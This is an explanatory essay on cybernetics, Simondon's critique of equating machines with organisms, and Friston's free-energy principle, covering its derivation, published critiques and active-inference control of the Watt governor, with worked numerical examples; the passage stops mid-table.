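# The free-energy principle and diverse intelligence: a revival of the continuity between machines and organisms?

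## What did cybernetics equate, and what did Simondon object to?

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, took shape in the 1940s. Its founders argued that animals and self-correcting machines reach their goals by the same means. The strong form of this idea, the cybernetic equivalence, holds that self-regulating machines and living organisms are the same kind of system because they regulate themselves in the same way. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) admired cybernetics but rejected the equivalence in 1958. The question is open again because the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the biologist Michael Levin again describe cells, animals and machines in one vocabulary.

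### Feedback and purpose

A thermostat illustrates negative feedback, the mechanism that the rest of this section builds on. Someone sets it to 20 °C, a sensor measures the room's temperature, and the device compares the reading with 20. If the room is colder, the heating comes on; once the room reaches 20, the heating goes off. The target value, here 20 °C, is called the set-point, and the gap between it and the reading is the error. In negative feedback, a measured deviation from a target drives an action that reduces the deviation. In positive feedback, the action increases the deviation, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound climbs to a howl. People used negative feedback long before there was a theory of it. The Greek inventor Ktesibios needed a steady flow for his water clock, so he kept the water in its vessel at a constant level. *The Things We Do* points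 out that a flush toilet works in much the same way.

Negative feedback can also go wrong. Suppose a controller checks the room once an hour and heats or cools it by g times the error. The next error is then

e(next) = (1 − g) × e(now).

With g = 0.5, an error of 2 degrees shrinks to 1 and then to 0.5. With g = 2.5, the controller overshoots. A room 2 degrees too cold becomes 3 degrees too warm, then 4.5 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing. Both cases use the same circuit and differ only in the strength of the correction.

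In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow based a definition of purpose on this circuit. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later called it "the first great paper on cybernetics" (quoted in Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*). Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived.

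They study an object from outside, recording its output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning any outside event that modifies it. They leave out its structure and inner organisation, an omission they call fundamental. They then classify behaviour through a series of divisions. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, even though its maker had a purpose, because its movement does not lead to a final condition.

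Purposeful behaviour involves feedback when signals from the goal steer it. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for any signal to travel from eye to muscle in time, so its strike has no feedback. A cat chasing a mouse uses both feedback and prediction, since it runs toward where the mouse will be. An amoeba follows a source without predicting anything.

Rosenblueth and colleagues then redefine teleology, the philosophical term for explanation by purposes. They restrict it to purposeful reactions controlled by the error of the reaction, which makes it a synonym for behaviour under negative feedback. Philosophers had distrusted purposes because a purpose seemed to be a cause that comes later than its effect. But an error signal acts in the present, so a torpedo can have a goal without a future event causing its behaviour.

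They offer one clinical case in support. A machine that corrects too strongly as it steers toward a moving light will swing past it, turn back, swing past it further, and miss. Something very similar happens when a patient with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, tries to carry a glass of water to the mouth. The hand swings more and more widely as it nears the lips, and the water spills. This likeness led them to suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement, but they report no measurements.

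The 1943 paper equates machines and organisms less fully than its reputation implies. It holds that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in both and that the methods for studying them are similar "at present". Whether the methods should stay the same depends, according to the paper, on whether one group has some quality that the other lacks, and no such difference has appeared "so far". The paper also acknowledges deep differences in structure. A television receiver builds its image by scanning one point after another at about 20 million a second, whereas the human eye has some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working side by side.

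Later statements went further. Wiener (1948) subtitled *Cybernetics* "control and communication in the animal and the machine". In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described the problem in both organisms and man-made machines as one of "signals in closed paths", and added that energy was immaterial to it.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby tested the idea with a machine he completed in 1948 and described at length in *Design for a Brain* (1952). He called it the homeostat, after homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's word for the way a body keeps such things as its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities an organism must keep within limits to survive, and the homeostat represented them with four pivoting magnets. Each magnet's deflection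 sent a current to all four units, including its own. As long as all the magnets stayed near the centre, the wiring stayed the same. When one swung past a limit, a stepping switch changed how its unit responded by moving it to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had filled with random values. The four switches allowed 390,625 combinations, and the machine kept stepping until it reached one in which all four magnets settled. Ashby could reverse a connection, or join two magnets with a rod, and the homeostat would search until it found a new combination that kept the magnets stable.

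It therefore has two loops. One corrects the magnets, and the other replaces the first loop's wiring whenever the correction fails. A thermostat has nothing like the second loop, and anyone who claims that machines cannot reorganise themselves has to account for that loop.

### What Simondon accepted and what he refused

Simondon was one of the few French philosophers of the early 1950s who saw more in cybernetics than a new form of mechanism or a threat. Heredia (2019), in *About the Reading and Conceptualization of Cybernetics in Simondon's Philosophy*, reports that he ranked Wiener's work with Descartes's *Discourse on Method* in importance, and that in 1953 he tried to start a study group on it, inviting Louis Althusser and Michel Foucault among others. In 1962 he organised a colloquium at Royaumont on the notion of information, where he introduced Wiener, according to Crevoisier and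 Widmaier (2023) in *Formation sur Gilbert Simondon (1re journée)*. He valued circular causality above all else in cybernetics. The signal that returns in a feedback loop carries very little energy, but it controls the energy that does the work. For example, the current from a thermostat's sensor controls the boiler that heats the room. Simondon considered this a new type of cause and denied that it was just another form of mechanism.

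In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, Simondon (1958) credits cybernetics with "the boundless merit of being the first inductive study of technical objects". But he objects to its "basic postulate that living beings and self-regulated technical objects are identical", which he says threatens to make cybernetics partly useless.

Simondon's argument depends on his concept of concretization. He calls an early engine abstract because each part has one job, and the designer treats its effects on the other parts as a nuisance. The cooling fins, for example, are added to the cylinder only to cool it. In a later engine, the fins also stiffen the cylinder head, which can then be thinner and so cools better. Without the fins, the cylinder would buckle under the gas pressure. This engine is more concrete because its parts depend on one another and their side effects have become functions.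 Simondon traces the same process through the radio valve and the X-ray tube, and finds that it moves in leaps, each of which redistributes functions among the parts.

As a technical object becomes more concrete, it needs less protection from its surroundings, and in that respect it grows more like a natural object. But it only tends toward the unity that living beings have from the start, and Simondon warns against confusing this tendency with the completed state. He adds that physical causes alone would not have produced the concrete engine; a living being had to think out the goal and bring it about.

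For Simondon, a hothouse flower bred to give petals and no seed is artificial, because it survives only through a gardener's care and the regulated air of the greenhouse. His distinction is therefore not simply between manufactured and natural things. Lamy-Rested (2023), in *An Adventure of Exteriorization*, argues from a close reading of the same book that Simondon ends by blurring the distinction between organic and inorganic on which the book seems to rest. This argument has some merit. The chapter supports its claims about machines with evidence from decades of engineering, but it does little more than assert that living things are concrete from the beginning. A biologist might reply that organisms too carry leftover parts and badly matched functions.

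Simondon makes two further claims in the book's introduction. The first is that robots do not exist. By "robot" he means an imagined double of a human being, with a will and intentions, which is "no more a machine than a statue is a living being". The claim does not apply to real automatic machines, which Simondon distinguishes from robots in a 1953 essay excerpted in Alombert's *La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon*. There he writes that a robot imitates a human for the benefit of a spectator, while an automaton performs a task by whatever method suits its structure. A calculating machine, for example, replaces the human calculator without resembling one, since it works in binary, which a person would find exhausting.

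Simondon's other claim is that the best machines are open. They keep what he calls a margin of indetermination, some latitude in how they work that lets outside information make a difference. The same 1950s computer, for example, could extract cube roots or translate a simple text, depending on its program. Simondon rejects the popular view that a more automatic machine is a better one, because making a machine fully automatic means giving up many of its possible uses. Open machines need a person among them as organiser and "living interpreter", as the players in an orchestra need a conductor. Even when two oscillators exchange signals directly, a person has set the latitude within which they do so.

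The historian of cybernetics Mathieu Triclot finds this unfair to Wiener, whose automata always communicate with their surroundings. Heredia, who quotes the complaint, answers that Simondon was attacking the closed automaton as an ideal and counted cybernetic machines among the open ones. Triclot seems right at least that openness does not divide the two men. A torpedo that steers by its target is open to information in a plain sense. Wiener and Simondon disagree about what the machine can do with that information.

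Simondon's fullest treatment of that point is in a supplementary note to his main doctoral thesis, which Alombert also reprints. He writes there that a machine has questions to solve but no problems. Its structure determines in advance what kind of information it can acquire, so the information it receives already fits, and it only has to store it or act on it. A living individual also takes in information that does not fit. When enough of this builds up, the individual changes its own structure to absorb it, and its ends may change too. Simondon calls this a conversion. As an example, he says that the best calculating machine has less reality than an ignorant slave, because the slave can revolt. A machine can break down, and its behaviour may then look like madness, but a breakdown does not give it new ends, as a revolt does for the slave. Heredia quotes a shorter version from the 1958 book,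 in which the living being turns information into new forms, while the machine runs on the forms its builder gave it.

The homeostat looks like a counterexample, since it changes its own structure in sudden jumps. Simondon does not mention Ashby in the note, but he does consider a machine that regulates its own goal-directed mechanisms. He argues that such a machine only fits itself ever more tightly to one environment. He calls this training and distinguishes it from learning, which leaves a being better prepared for different environments. This is half right about the homeostat. Ashby's machine could cope with disturbances he had not planned for in detail, which is more than a tighter fit to one environment. But all 25 settings of each switch were in place beforehand, and the machine could not change its goal, which was to bring the magnets back inside limits that Ashby had chosen.

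This rests on a difference between two ways of lasting, homeostasis and metastability. Homeostasis keeps a variable near a value and brings it back after a disturbance. That value can change. In a fever the body maintains a higher temperature than usual, and McCulloch's paper already allows for demands that alter a system's target value. A metastable state persists but holds unspent potential, so a small event can set off a new structure. Very pure water, for example, can stay liquid well below 0 °C until a speck of ice makes it freeze. Nothing in the water measures an error or restores a norm. Simondon thinks metastability is the better model of individuation, his term for the process by which an individual comes to be. He argues that negative feedback cannot be the primary notion, because it presupposes an individual and an environment that already exist and then describes how one adjusts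 to the other. In a text of 1954 he credits the word "metastable" to Wiener, himself a cyberneticist.

Simondon wanted to outlaw comparisons of the outward behaviour of animals and machines, because he thought that what a spectator sees from outside is not an object of science. Mills (2014), in *Gilbert Simondon*, lists the comparison of animals with machines among the poor analogies that Simondon saw in cybernetics, but this holds only for comparisons of behaviour. Simondon still accepted comparisons of operations, meaning what a process does and how it converts energy and information. In a passage that Crevoisier and Widmaier include, he even likened a technical object that mechanics can take apart and renew, such as a locomotive, to a growing organism. He conceded that an automaton can be the functional equivalent of life, since life includes automatism, self-regulation and homeostasis,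 but wrote that it is never the functional equivalent of the individual.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) did not assert the identity between machines and organisms that Simondon attacks, and it allowed that a difference might yet be found. But its method made a difference hard to find, because studying only inputs and outputs leaves out a system's inner organisation and its history, and Simondon's case depends on both.

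### Four questions for any later theory

Simondon's objection leads to four questions to ask of any theory that describes machines and organisms in the same terms, though he did not draw up such a test himself.

1. Where did the system come from? A thermostat owes its parts, its boundary and its target to a designer. An organism grows, and its parts form along with the whole. A theory that begins with a finished system, already marked off from its surroundings, may describe both correctly and still miss this difference.

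2. Can it change its own norms? The thermostat cannot, and the homeostat changes only its means. Fever is a harder case, because a body that raises its set-point may still be serving a fixed norm, survival. Machine learning makes the question harder again: Reigeluth (2017), in *Aliénation, travail et culture technique chez Simondon*, asks how to conceive of a technical object whose ends depend partly on its own activity and no longer only on the norms that people build into it.

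3. Is it stable or metastable? The test is what happens after a disturbance. A stable system returns to its earlier state, or to another that its design already contained. A metastable one can take on a structure that it did not have before, and the disturbance then counts as the start of something new.

4. For whom does its information have meaning? Simondon distinguishes the signal, which a sender transmits, from information proper, which a receiver works into its own functioning after meeting something that did not match its existing form. A reading of 17 °C switches on the boiler. That the room is too cold is a fact for the person who lives in it and who chose 20.

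## How does the free-energy principle get from staying in existence to having beliefs?

The founders of cybernetics asked when behaviour counts as purposeful, while Karl Friston starts from the fact that some things last. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask, "if things exist, what must they do?" Their answer, the free-energy principle (FEP), is that if a system keeps its boundary and its typical states, an observer can describe it as minimizing variational free energy. Statisticians minimize the same quantity when they infer hidden causes from data, so if the principle is right, anything that lasts behaves as though it held beliefs about its surroundings.

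### Lasting means returning to the same few states

The molecules of a human body could take up vastly more arrangements than they ever do, but homeostasis keeps bringing the body back to the few in which it can live. Friston describes such a system, together with its surroundings, by the equation

rate of change of x = f(x) + noise.

Here x stands for the values of all the variables, and the flow, f(x), gives the direction they would move if nothing disturbed them. If the system lasts, the share of time it spends in each state settles into a fixed probability distribution, p(x).

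The surprise of a state x is −ln p(x), the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A state with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. The word is technical and implies no feeling. Lying on a beach has very high surprise for a fish because living fish are hardly ever there.

Noise keeps pushing the system toward improbable states. If p(x) still stays fixed, the flow must be counteracting the noise. Friston and colleagues use a standard result from statistical physics to split the flow into two main parts. One reduces surprise by moving the system toward more probable states, which offsets the spreading caused by noise. The other circulates among states of equal surprise, and Friston and colleagues associate it with rhythms such as breathing and the daily cycle.

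So a system that lasts tends, on average, to reduce its own surprise. The argument so far does not involve beliefs. The same mathematics applies to a marble in a gently shaken bowl, which keeps rolling back toward the bottom, where it spends most of its time.

### Free energy as a ceiling on surprise

Suppose an animal in the undergrowth hears a rustle. To compute how surprising the rustle is, it would have to add up the probability of hearing one under every possible cause, and in any realistic setting there are far too many causes to add up. Variational free energy replaces this sum with something easier to compute. It needs a generative model, p(o,s), which gives the joint probability of each observation o and hidden cause s, and a guess, q(s), about how likely each cause is. The free energy is then

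F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)] = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o).

E_q is an average weighted by the guess. The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprise of the observation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the guess is from the posterior p(s|o), which is the probability of each cause given the observation, by Bayes' rule. The KL term is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so F is never less than the surprise.

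Suppose the rustle has two possible causes, a predator or the wind, each with a prior probability of 0.5. A predator makes a rustle with probability 0.8, and the wind with probability 0.2. The probability of a rustle is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its surprise is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a predator is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

| Guessed probability of a predator | Gap (KL) | Surprise | Free energy F |
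|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 0.181 | 0.693 | 0.874 |

An animal that keeps guessing 0.5 has a free energy, F, of 0.916. Moving the guess to the correct posterior lowers F to 0.693, which equals the surprise, and overshooting to near certainty raises it again. Anything that adjusts its guess to minimize F therefore reaches the same answer as Bayes' rule, without computing p(o).

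Free energy also equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity measures how far the guess has moved from the prior, and accuracy measures how well it accounts for the observation. The guess of 0.5 has no complexity but accounts badly for the rustle, so its free energy is 0 + 0.916 = 0.916. The guess of 0.8 has a complexity of 0.193 but fits better, so its free energy is lower, at 0.193 + 0.500 = 0.693. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, explains the complexity term as a penalty for giving up what the model had already learned. Machine-learning engineers use the same quantity with the sign reversed and call it the evidence lower bound, as *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) points out. Free energy in this sense is distinct from the free energy of thermodynamics.

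### The Markov blanket, and where beliefs come in

The animal in the example already had a guess. To build a physics of lasting things, Friston has to identify what plays the part of the guess in a cell or a stone, and for that he needs to separate the inside from the outside. He does this with a concept from statistics called a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. For example, the parents' genes form a Markov blanket between a grandmother's genes and her grandchild's. The grandmother's genes help to predict the grandchild's, but they add nothing once a geneticist knows both parents' genes.

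Friston sorts all variables into four sets. In a cell, the internal states are those of its contents, and the external states are those of everything beyond it. The blanket between them has two parts. Sensory states, such as those of the cell's surface, respond to the outside and influence the inside. Active states, such as those of the protein filaments that move the membrane, respond to the inside and influence the outside. Internal states do not act directly on sensory ones, nor external states on active ones. The blanket condition is

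p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket).

Suppose a bacterium's receptors are binding a certain amount of sugar. Given that state of the blanket, one concentration of a signalling chemical inside the cell is most likely, and some range of sugar levels in the water is likely. The same is true of every other blanket state, so each typical internal state can be paired with a probability distribution over the outside. Friston uses that distribution as the guess q. The internal chemical then "encodes a belief" about the sugar, and when the receptors' state changes, the chemical's typical concentration shifts and the bacterium looks as if it is updating that belief.

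This step adds no new physics. Friston and colleagues write that they define the belief "stipulatively", as the distribution over external states given the sensory ones. The gap between the belief and that distribution is then zero by definition, so free energy equals surprise, and the downhill flow on surprise from the first step is also a downhill flow on free energy. Friston and colleagues ask whether this is "just teleological window-dressing", and reply that the equations for the system's most likely path, once rewritten to include velocity, acceleration and so on, coincide with those of a Bayesian filter, an algorithm engineers use to track a moving target from noisy readings. The correspondence is mathematical, not just a choice of words.

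However, the derivation also works in the other direction. Friston and colleagues note that one could swap the labels, calling the inside the outside and the sensory states active, and describe external states as tracking internal ones in the same way. By this reasoning, the pond has beliefs about the bacterium. The derivation shows that the two sides of a boundary change together, but not which side, if either, has beliefs.

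### Acting, and choosing between futures

Adjusting the guess can lower free energy only as far as the surprise. To lower it further, a system has to change what it observes. Suppose a lizard's model gives probability 0.9 to being somewhere warm, and its skin sensors give a warm reading with probability 0.8 in a warm place and 0.2 in a cold one. A warm reading then has probability 0.74 and a surprise of 0.30 nats, while a cold reading has probability 0.26 and a surprise of 1.35 nats. The lizard can't bring the free energy of a cold reading below 1.35 by changing its guess, but it can replace that reading with a warm one by crawling into the sun. This account of action, in which a system changes its inputs to fit what its model predicts or prefers, is called active inference. The lizard's prior of 0.9 plays the same role as a thermostat's set-point, and engineers can write ordinary feedback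 controllers in this form.

A planner also has to compare observations that it has not yet made. For this Friston and colleagues use expected free energy, which scores a whole course of action:

G = risk + ambiguity.

Risk is the KL divergence between the states the course of action is likely to bring about and the states the system prefers. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about what the system would observe in those states. If the lizard stays put, with even odds of ending up warm or cold, its risk is 0.51 and its ambiguity is 0.50, so G is 1.01. If it moves to a sunny rock, where it has a 0.9 chance of warmth, its risk is 0 and G is 0.50. A burrow offers the same chance of warmth, but the lizard's skin reads at random there, so G is 0.69. The lizard should choose the rock because it has the lowest G.

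The ambiguity term is meant to explain curiosity. Friston and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated agent that views a picture of a face through a small moving window and must infer whether the face is upright, upside down or rotated. The agent chose each of eight eye movements by its expected free energy. It looked where it expected to learn most, tended not to return to places it had just sampled, and grew steadily more confident that the face was upright. Expected free energy reduces to a known method for steering a system toward preferred states if the ambiguity term is dropped, and to a rule statisticians use to design informative experiments if the preferences are dropped.

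The simulation works because its builders gave the agent a model, preferences and a way to compute G, so it does not show that whatever persists must plan. The formal derivation of G also needs the extra assumption that noise in the system's own motion is negligible. Friston and colleagues call systems that meet this assumption precise particles, and suggest that living things are among them. They need a distinction like this because the argument up to that point applies, in their words, to "candle flames and concierges" alike.

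### From a theory of the brain to a physics of things

The principle was at first only about brains. In 2010 Friston presented it as a possible unified theory of the brain, and *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) still reviewed it as a proposal about how brains combine perception, action and learning. On that view, neurons carry out the inference. Some groups of neurons send predictions and others send back errors, and experiments can look for both.

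*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) traces how the argument changed. The early, informal version was that an organism has to resist disorder, so it has to keep its surprise low. In 2013 Friston added the Markov blanket and tried to derive inference from the dynamics alone. By the time of his 2019 monograph, *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, the argument covered any "thing", defined as whatever has a Markov blanket. Proponents now often call the result Bayesian mechanics, by analogy with classical and quantum mechanics.

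As the free-energy principle widened in scope, it became a different kind of claim. A theory of the brain is a claim about how a particular organ computes. The later principle is that an observer can describe any lasting thing as if it computed. Brain recordings can support the brain theory but not the later principle, which would hold whatever the recordings showed. Aguilera and colleagues add that models of neurons, bacteria and plants draw much of their "intellectual and rhetorical support" from the general principle, even where they do not strictly depend on it. Whether the principle's derivation is sound therefore matters well beyond physics.

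### Gaps in the proof

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) divides the 2013 argument into six steps and finds faults in several. The first is that Friston had used "blanket" both for a pattern of influence, in which inside and outside never act on each other directly, and for the statistical independence defined above. The paper proves that neither implies the other. One of its counterexamples has four variables, one of each kind. The internal and external variables don't directly influence each other, but they have a correlation of about 0.15 even when the two blanket variables are known.

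This happens because the blanket's present state is a poor record of its past. A disturbance that crosses the membrane can leave correlated traces on both sides that last after the membrane itself has recovered.

A second fault lies in the step from physics to belief. In 2013 Friston argued that the gap between the guess and the posterior must have reached its minimum, because its slope is zero. Biehl and colleagues answered that a quantity whose slope is zero everywhere is constant, so it has no minimum to reach, and they gave an example in which the constant can be arbitrarily large. In the rustle example, the gap might stay at 0.223 for ever. Free energy would then rise and fall with surprise, but the guess would never get closer to the posterior.

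In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) conceded that the early papers had left assumptions unstated, and they restricted the principle to systems that meet both blanket conditions. They also acknowledged at least one technical error in the 2019 monograph. They replied that the size of the gap between free energy and surprise does not matter if the gap is constant, because the two then have the same slopes and the system moves identically whichever one an observer uses to describe it. They did not guarantee that the gap is constant. One can set it to zero by definition, which makes the inference exact but leaves the form of the beliefs unspecified, or specify a form and accept an unknown gap.

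The reply preserves the equations but somewhat weakens the meaning of "inference". Inference normally means improving a guess as evidence comes in, which a system with a large constant gap does not do. Friston, Da Costa and Parr retreat from the stronger claim that lasting systems minimize variational free energy. They write that the principle implies only that one can always interpret such systems as approximating approximate Bayesian inference.

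Biehl and colleagues also questioned the newer versions, in which the belief belongs to the typical internal state for a given blanket state. The blanket state completely determines that typical state, so the typical state cannot carry any information about the outside that the blanket lacks, and the actual internal state may seldom be near it. The 2020 reply accepts that inference appears "only in expectation", and compares this to the way neuroscientists average a brain's response over many trials. That comparison is fair when single responses scatter around the average, but not when a system flips between two states and its average is a state it never occupies. Biehl and colleagues make clear that these problems do not affect models that assume a free-energy-minimizing agent from the start.

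### How many systems meet the conditions

Even if every step of the theorem is correct, it may apply to very few systems. Aguilera and colleagues checked its conditions in the simplest systems that could satisfy them, where all influences are weak and proportional to the variables. A blanket exists if the influences are so weak that their products can be ignored. When the products are too large to ignore, the blanket generally disappears, unless the influences run around a single loop or happen to cancel.

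The derivation also requires that the circulating part of the flow does not cross between the four sets of variables. In these systems, this holds only if the sets influence each other equally in both directions. A retina is far from meeting that condition, because light affects the eye strongly but is hardly affected by it. Friston, Da Costa and Parr had already loosened the derivation's requirement, but Aguilera and colleagues found similar problems with the looser version.

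Their deepest objection is that the principle describes how a system moves on average over all the occasions when its blanket is in a given state, but what the system does on one occasion depends on how it got there. In their simulations, a path that followed the average flow soon drifted away from the real path, even with tiny amounts of noise. To first order, the two paths agreed only in a system that had no noise and observed its environment without affecting it. They compare the principle to the statement that a population maximizes its fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what one animal will do next.

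In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) welcomed the critique but argued that it misinterprets how surprise and free energy relate, especially at their minima. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) granted that the derivations are largely correct on two points and that the usual formulation is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectured that a version describing whole paths instead of momentary states would restore the principle's scope.

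Friston and colleagues set out such a version in their 2022 paper, and it answers part of the criticism. If inside and outside never influence each other directly, their histories are independent given the blanket's whole history and the starting point. The traces that a past disturbance left on both sides are no longer a problem, because the blanket's history now includes the disturbance. For precise particles, every actual path is also the most likely one, so the worry about averages no longer applies either. Friston and colleagues argue that large groups of neurons come close to this ideal because their individual noise cancels out. But this version makes it much easier for something to count as having a blanket, since it requires only that influence between inside and outside pass through something in between.

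A recent computer experiment shows how little we may then learn from a blanket. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated two chemicals that react and diffuse to form spots. The spots grow, divide, compete for material and die, so they seem good candidates for Friston's "things". From about 96,000 observations of single spots, Pearson estimated how much information the interior carries about the surroundings, first without knowing anything else and then knowing the state of various candidate blankets.

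With nothing else known, the shared information was 0.075 nats. Knowing the state of a good blanket should bring it close to zero. Knowing the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge raised it to 0.130, because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, and knowing that difference helps in working out one side from the other. Knowing the concentrations at the edge lowered it only to 0.061. A band of surrounding fluid about as thick as the spot's radius screened off what lay beyond it, with at most 0.005 nats remaining, but a thinner band did the same for patches of fluid that contained no spot.

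Pearson also constructed a variational free energy for the spots. Averaged over 689 divisions, it followed a lifelike pattern, rising as a spot approached division and falling afterwards. The chemistry that produced this pattern contains no guess, model or inference. Pearson notes that the experiment compares single moments, uses rough summaries of inside and outside, and has no noise in its equations. It therefore does not refute the version of the principle about whole paths, but it shows that a lifelike pattern in free energy is no evidence that a system infers anything.

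### Whose boundary is it?

Even where a Markov blanket exists, it may be a feature of how a system is described more than of the system itself. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues argued this in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), which drew 35 published commentaries. Their co-author Baltieri (2021) summarizes the central distinction between two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a tool for reasoning about a statistical model, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be the real boundary between an agent and its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues object to arguments that use the mathematics of Pearl blankets to draw conclusions about Friston blankets.

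The family tree is a problem for this view, because the parents screen off the child from the grandmother but don't form a physical boundary around the child. They are a blanket in a model whose variables are people's genes, and a model with other variables would have other blankets. Calling a blanket the edge of an organism therefore requires a reason to think the model has the right variables, and the independence condition cannot provide one.

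The commentators disagreed about how far to take this. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agreed that one should not mistake a tool for reality, but saw a continuum between the two where Bruineberg and colleagues saw a sharp line. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, challenged the article's view of blankets. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) placed the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", because a creature that acts has to model its own boundary to tell what its actions caused. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) went further than the original article, arguing that Friston blankets, even if one accepts them, do not do what the principle needs them to do.

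The continuum is a reasonable picture of scientific practice, since the boundaries in models sometimes correspond to real ones, such as cell membranes. But biologists knew from the membrane's chemistry and function that it was a boundary before anyone calculated a conditional probability.

### A law, a theorem or a method?

Friston and colleagues say that the free-energy principle is "not a falsifiable theory about the way 'things' behave". They compare it to Hamilton's principle of least action, from which physicists derive the motion of a ball or a planet. The free-energy principle describes things that someone has defined in a certain way, so a single contrary measurement could not overturn it. A critic could still show that some class of real systems does not meet the definition, so the principle's application to real systems can be tested.

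The core of the free-energy principle is best seen as a conditional theorem: if a system has a Markov blanket and a steady state, and certain further conditions hold, then its average behaviour has the same mathematical form as a kind of inference. The published proofs have needed repeated correction, and the conditions have changed each time. De Vries is accordingly cautious, writing that systems that keep their integrity can, "under suitable assumptions, be described as if they minimize variational free energy", which is a weaker claim than that they have beliefs.

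In practice, researchers use the principle to build models. A researcher writes a generative model for, say, a rat choosing between two arms of a maze, derives the behaviour that would minimize free energy under that model, and compares it with what the rat does. The specific model can fail this test, and Friston and colleagues accept that committing to one means committing to a falsifiable theory. Researchers disagree about whether such models predict anything distinctive. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports the complaint that active inference's predictions differ too little from those of rival theories to count as falsifiable.

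Some researchers sympathetic to the free-energy principle now use its tools without accepting its larger claim. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which sets out a theory of agency, uses Markov blankets and active inference but denies that having a blanket makes a system alive or an agent. In its order of explanation, "organizational closure comes first; Bayesian description comes second". Organizational closure means that the parts of a system produce and maintain one another. Friston's derivation does not require this.

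The division between principle and model also means that a failed prediction leads to changes only in the model. If the model predicts that the rat will turn right and it turns left, the researcher changes the preferences or expectations that the model assigns to the rat and runs the calculation again. The free-energy principle stays the same whichever way the rat turns.

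## Can a steam-engine governor be described as an agent?

The philosopher Nave (2022) objects in *Every body's gotta eat* that the free-energy principle redescribes the stability of an organism's essential variables as inference. Simple machines are a good test of this objection because engineers already know how they work and can see whether the new description adds anything. Researchers have applied this description to the Watt governor, which kept early steam engines at a steady speed, and to the feedback rule that controls most industrial equipment today.

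### How the governor works

A vertical spindle, geared to the engine's flywheel, carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the flywheel speeds up, the balls swing outward and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms closes the steam valve, so the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens again. The engine settles at the speed where the steam supply matches the load.

That speed varies with the load, so it is not quite a fixed set-point. In the standard equations, the steady speed is proportional to 1/√load, so a 10 per cent heavier load lowers it by about 5 per cent. The arms also settle at a lower angle, because the valve has to stay further open.

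In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can regulate itself without representing anything. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a new valve setting and then turn the valve. The governor doesn't work in steps, because its arms and the engine act on each other continuously. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) argues that people are uncomfortable calling the arm angle a representation mostly because the parts interact by force. Active inference seems to need an internal model, so the governor is a hard case for it.

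### From free energy to feedback

The simplest version of the calculation has three quantities: a reading y, an estimate μ of the true value, and a set-point d. If all the uncertainties follow bell curves, the free energy is, apart from constants,

F = ½π(y − μ)² + ½ρ(μ − d)².

The first term grows as the estimate moves away from the reading, and the second grows as the estimate moves away from the set-point, which active inference treats as a prior expectation. The weights π and ρ are precisions (inverse variances), so a large π represents a reliable sensor and a large ρ represents a strong expectation.

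Suppose a thermometer reads 17 °C, the set-point is 20, π is 1 and ρ is 3. The estimate that minimizes F is the weighted average (πy + ρd)/(π + ρ), which is 19.25. The remaining gap between reading and estimate is

y − μ = ρ(y − d)/(π + ρ) = −2.25.

Action can lower F only by changing the reading. If each unit of heating a raises the reading by c degrees, then moving downhill on F gives

rate of change of a = −cπ(y − μ) = −K(y − d), with K = cπρ/(π + ρ).

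The heating therefore increases for as long as the room is too cold, at a rate proportional to the error. Engineers call this integral control, because the heater's output at any moment is a running total of past errors. The estimate μ no longer appears in the rule, and very different estimates can produce the same behaviour, as these three controllers show (with c = 1):

| Sensor precision π | Set-point precision ρ | Estimate when the sensor reads 17 °C | Gain K |
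|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 19.25 °C | 0.75 |
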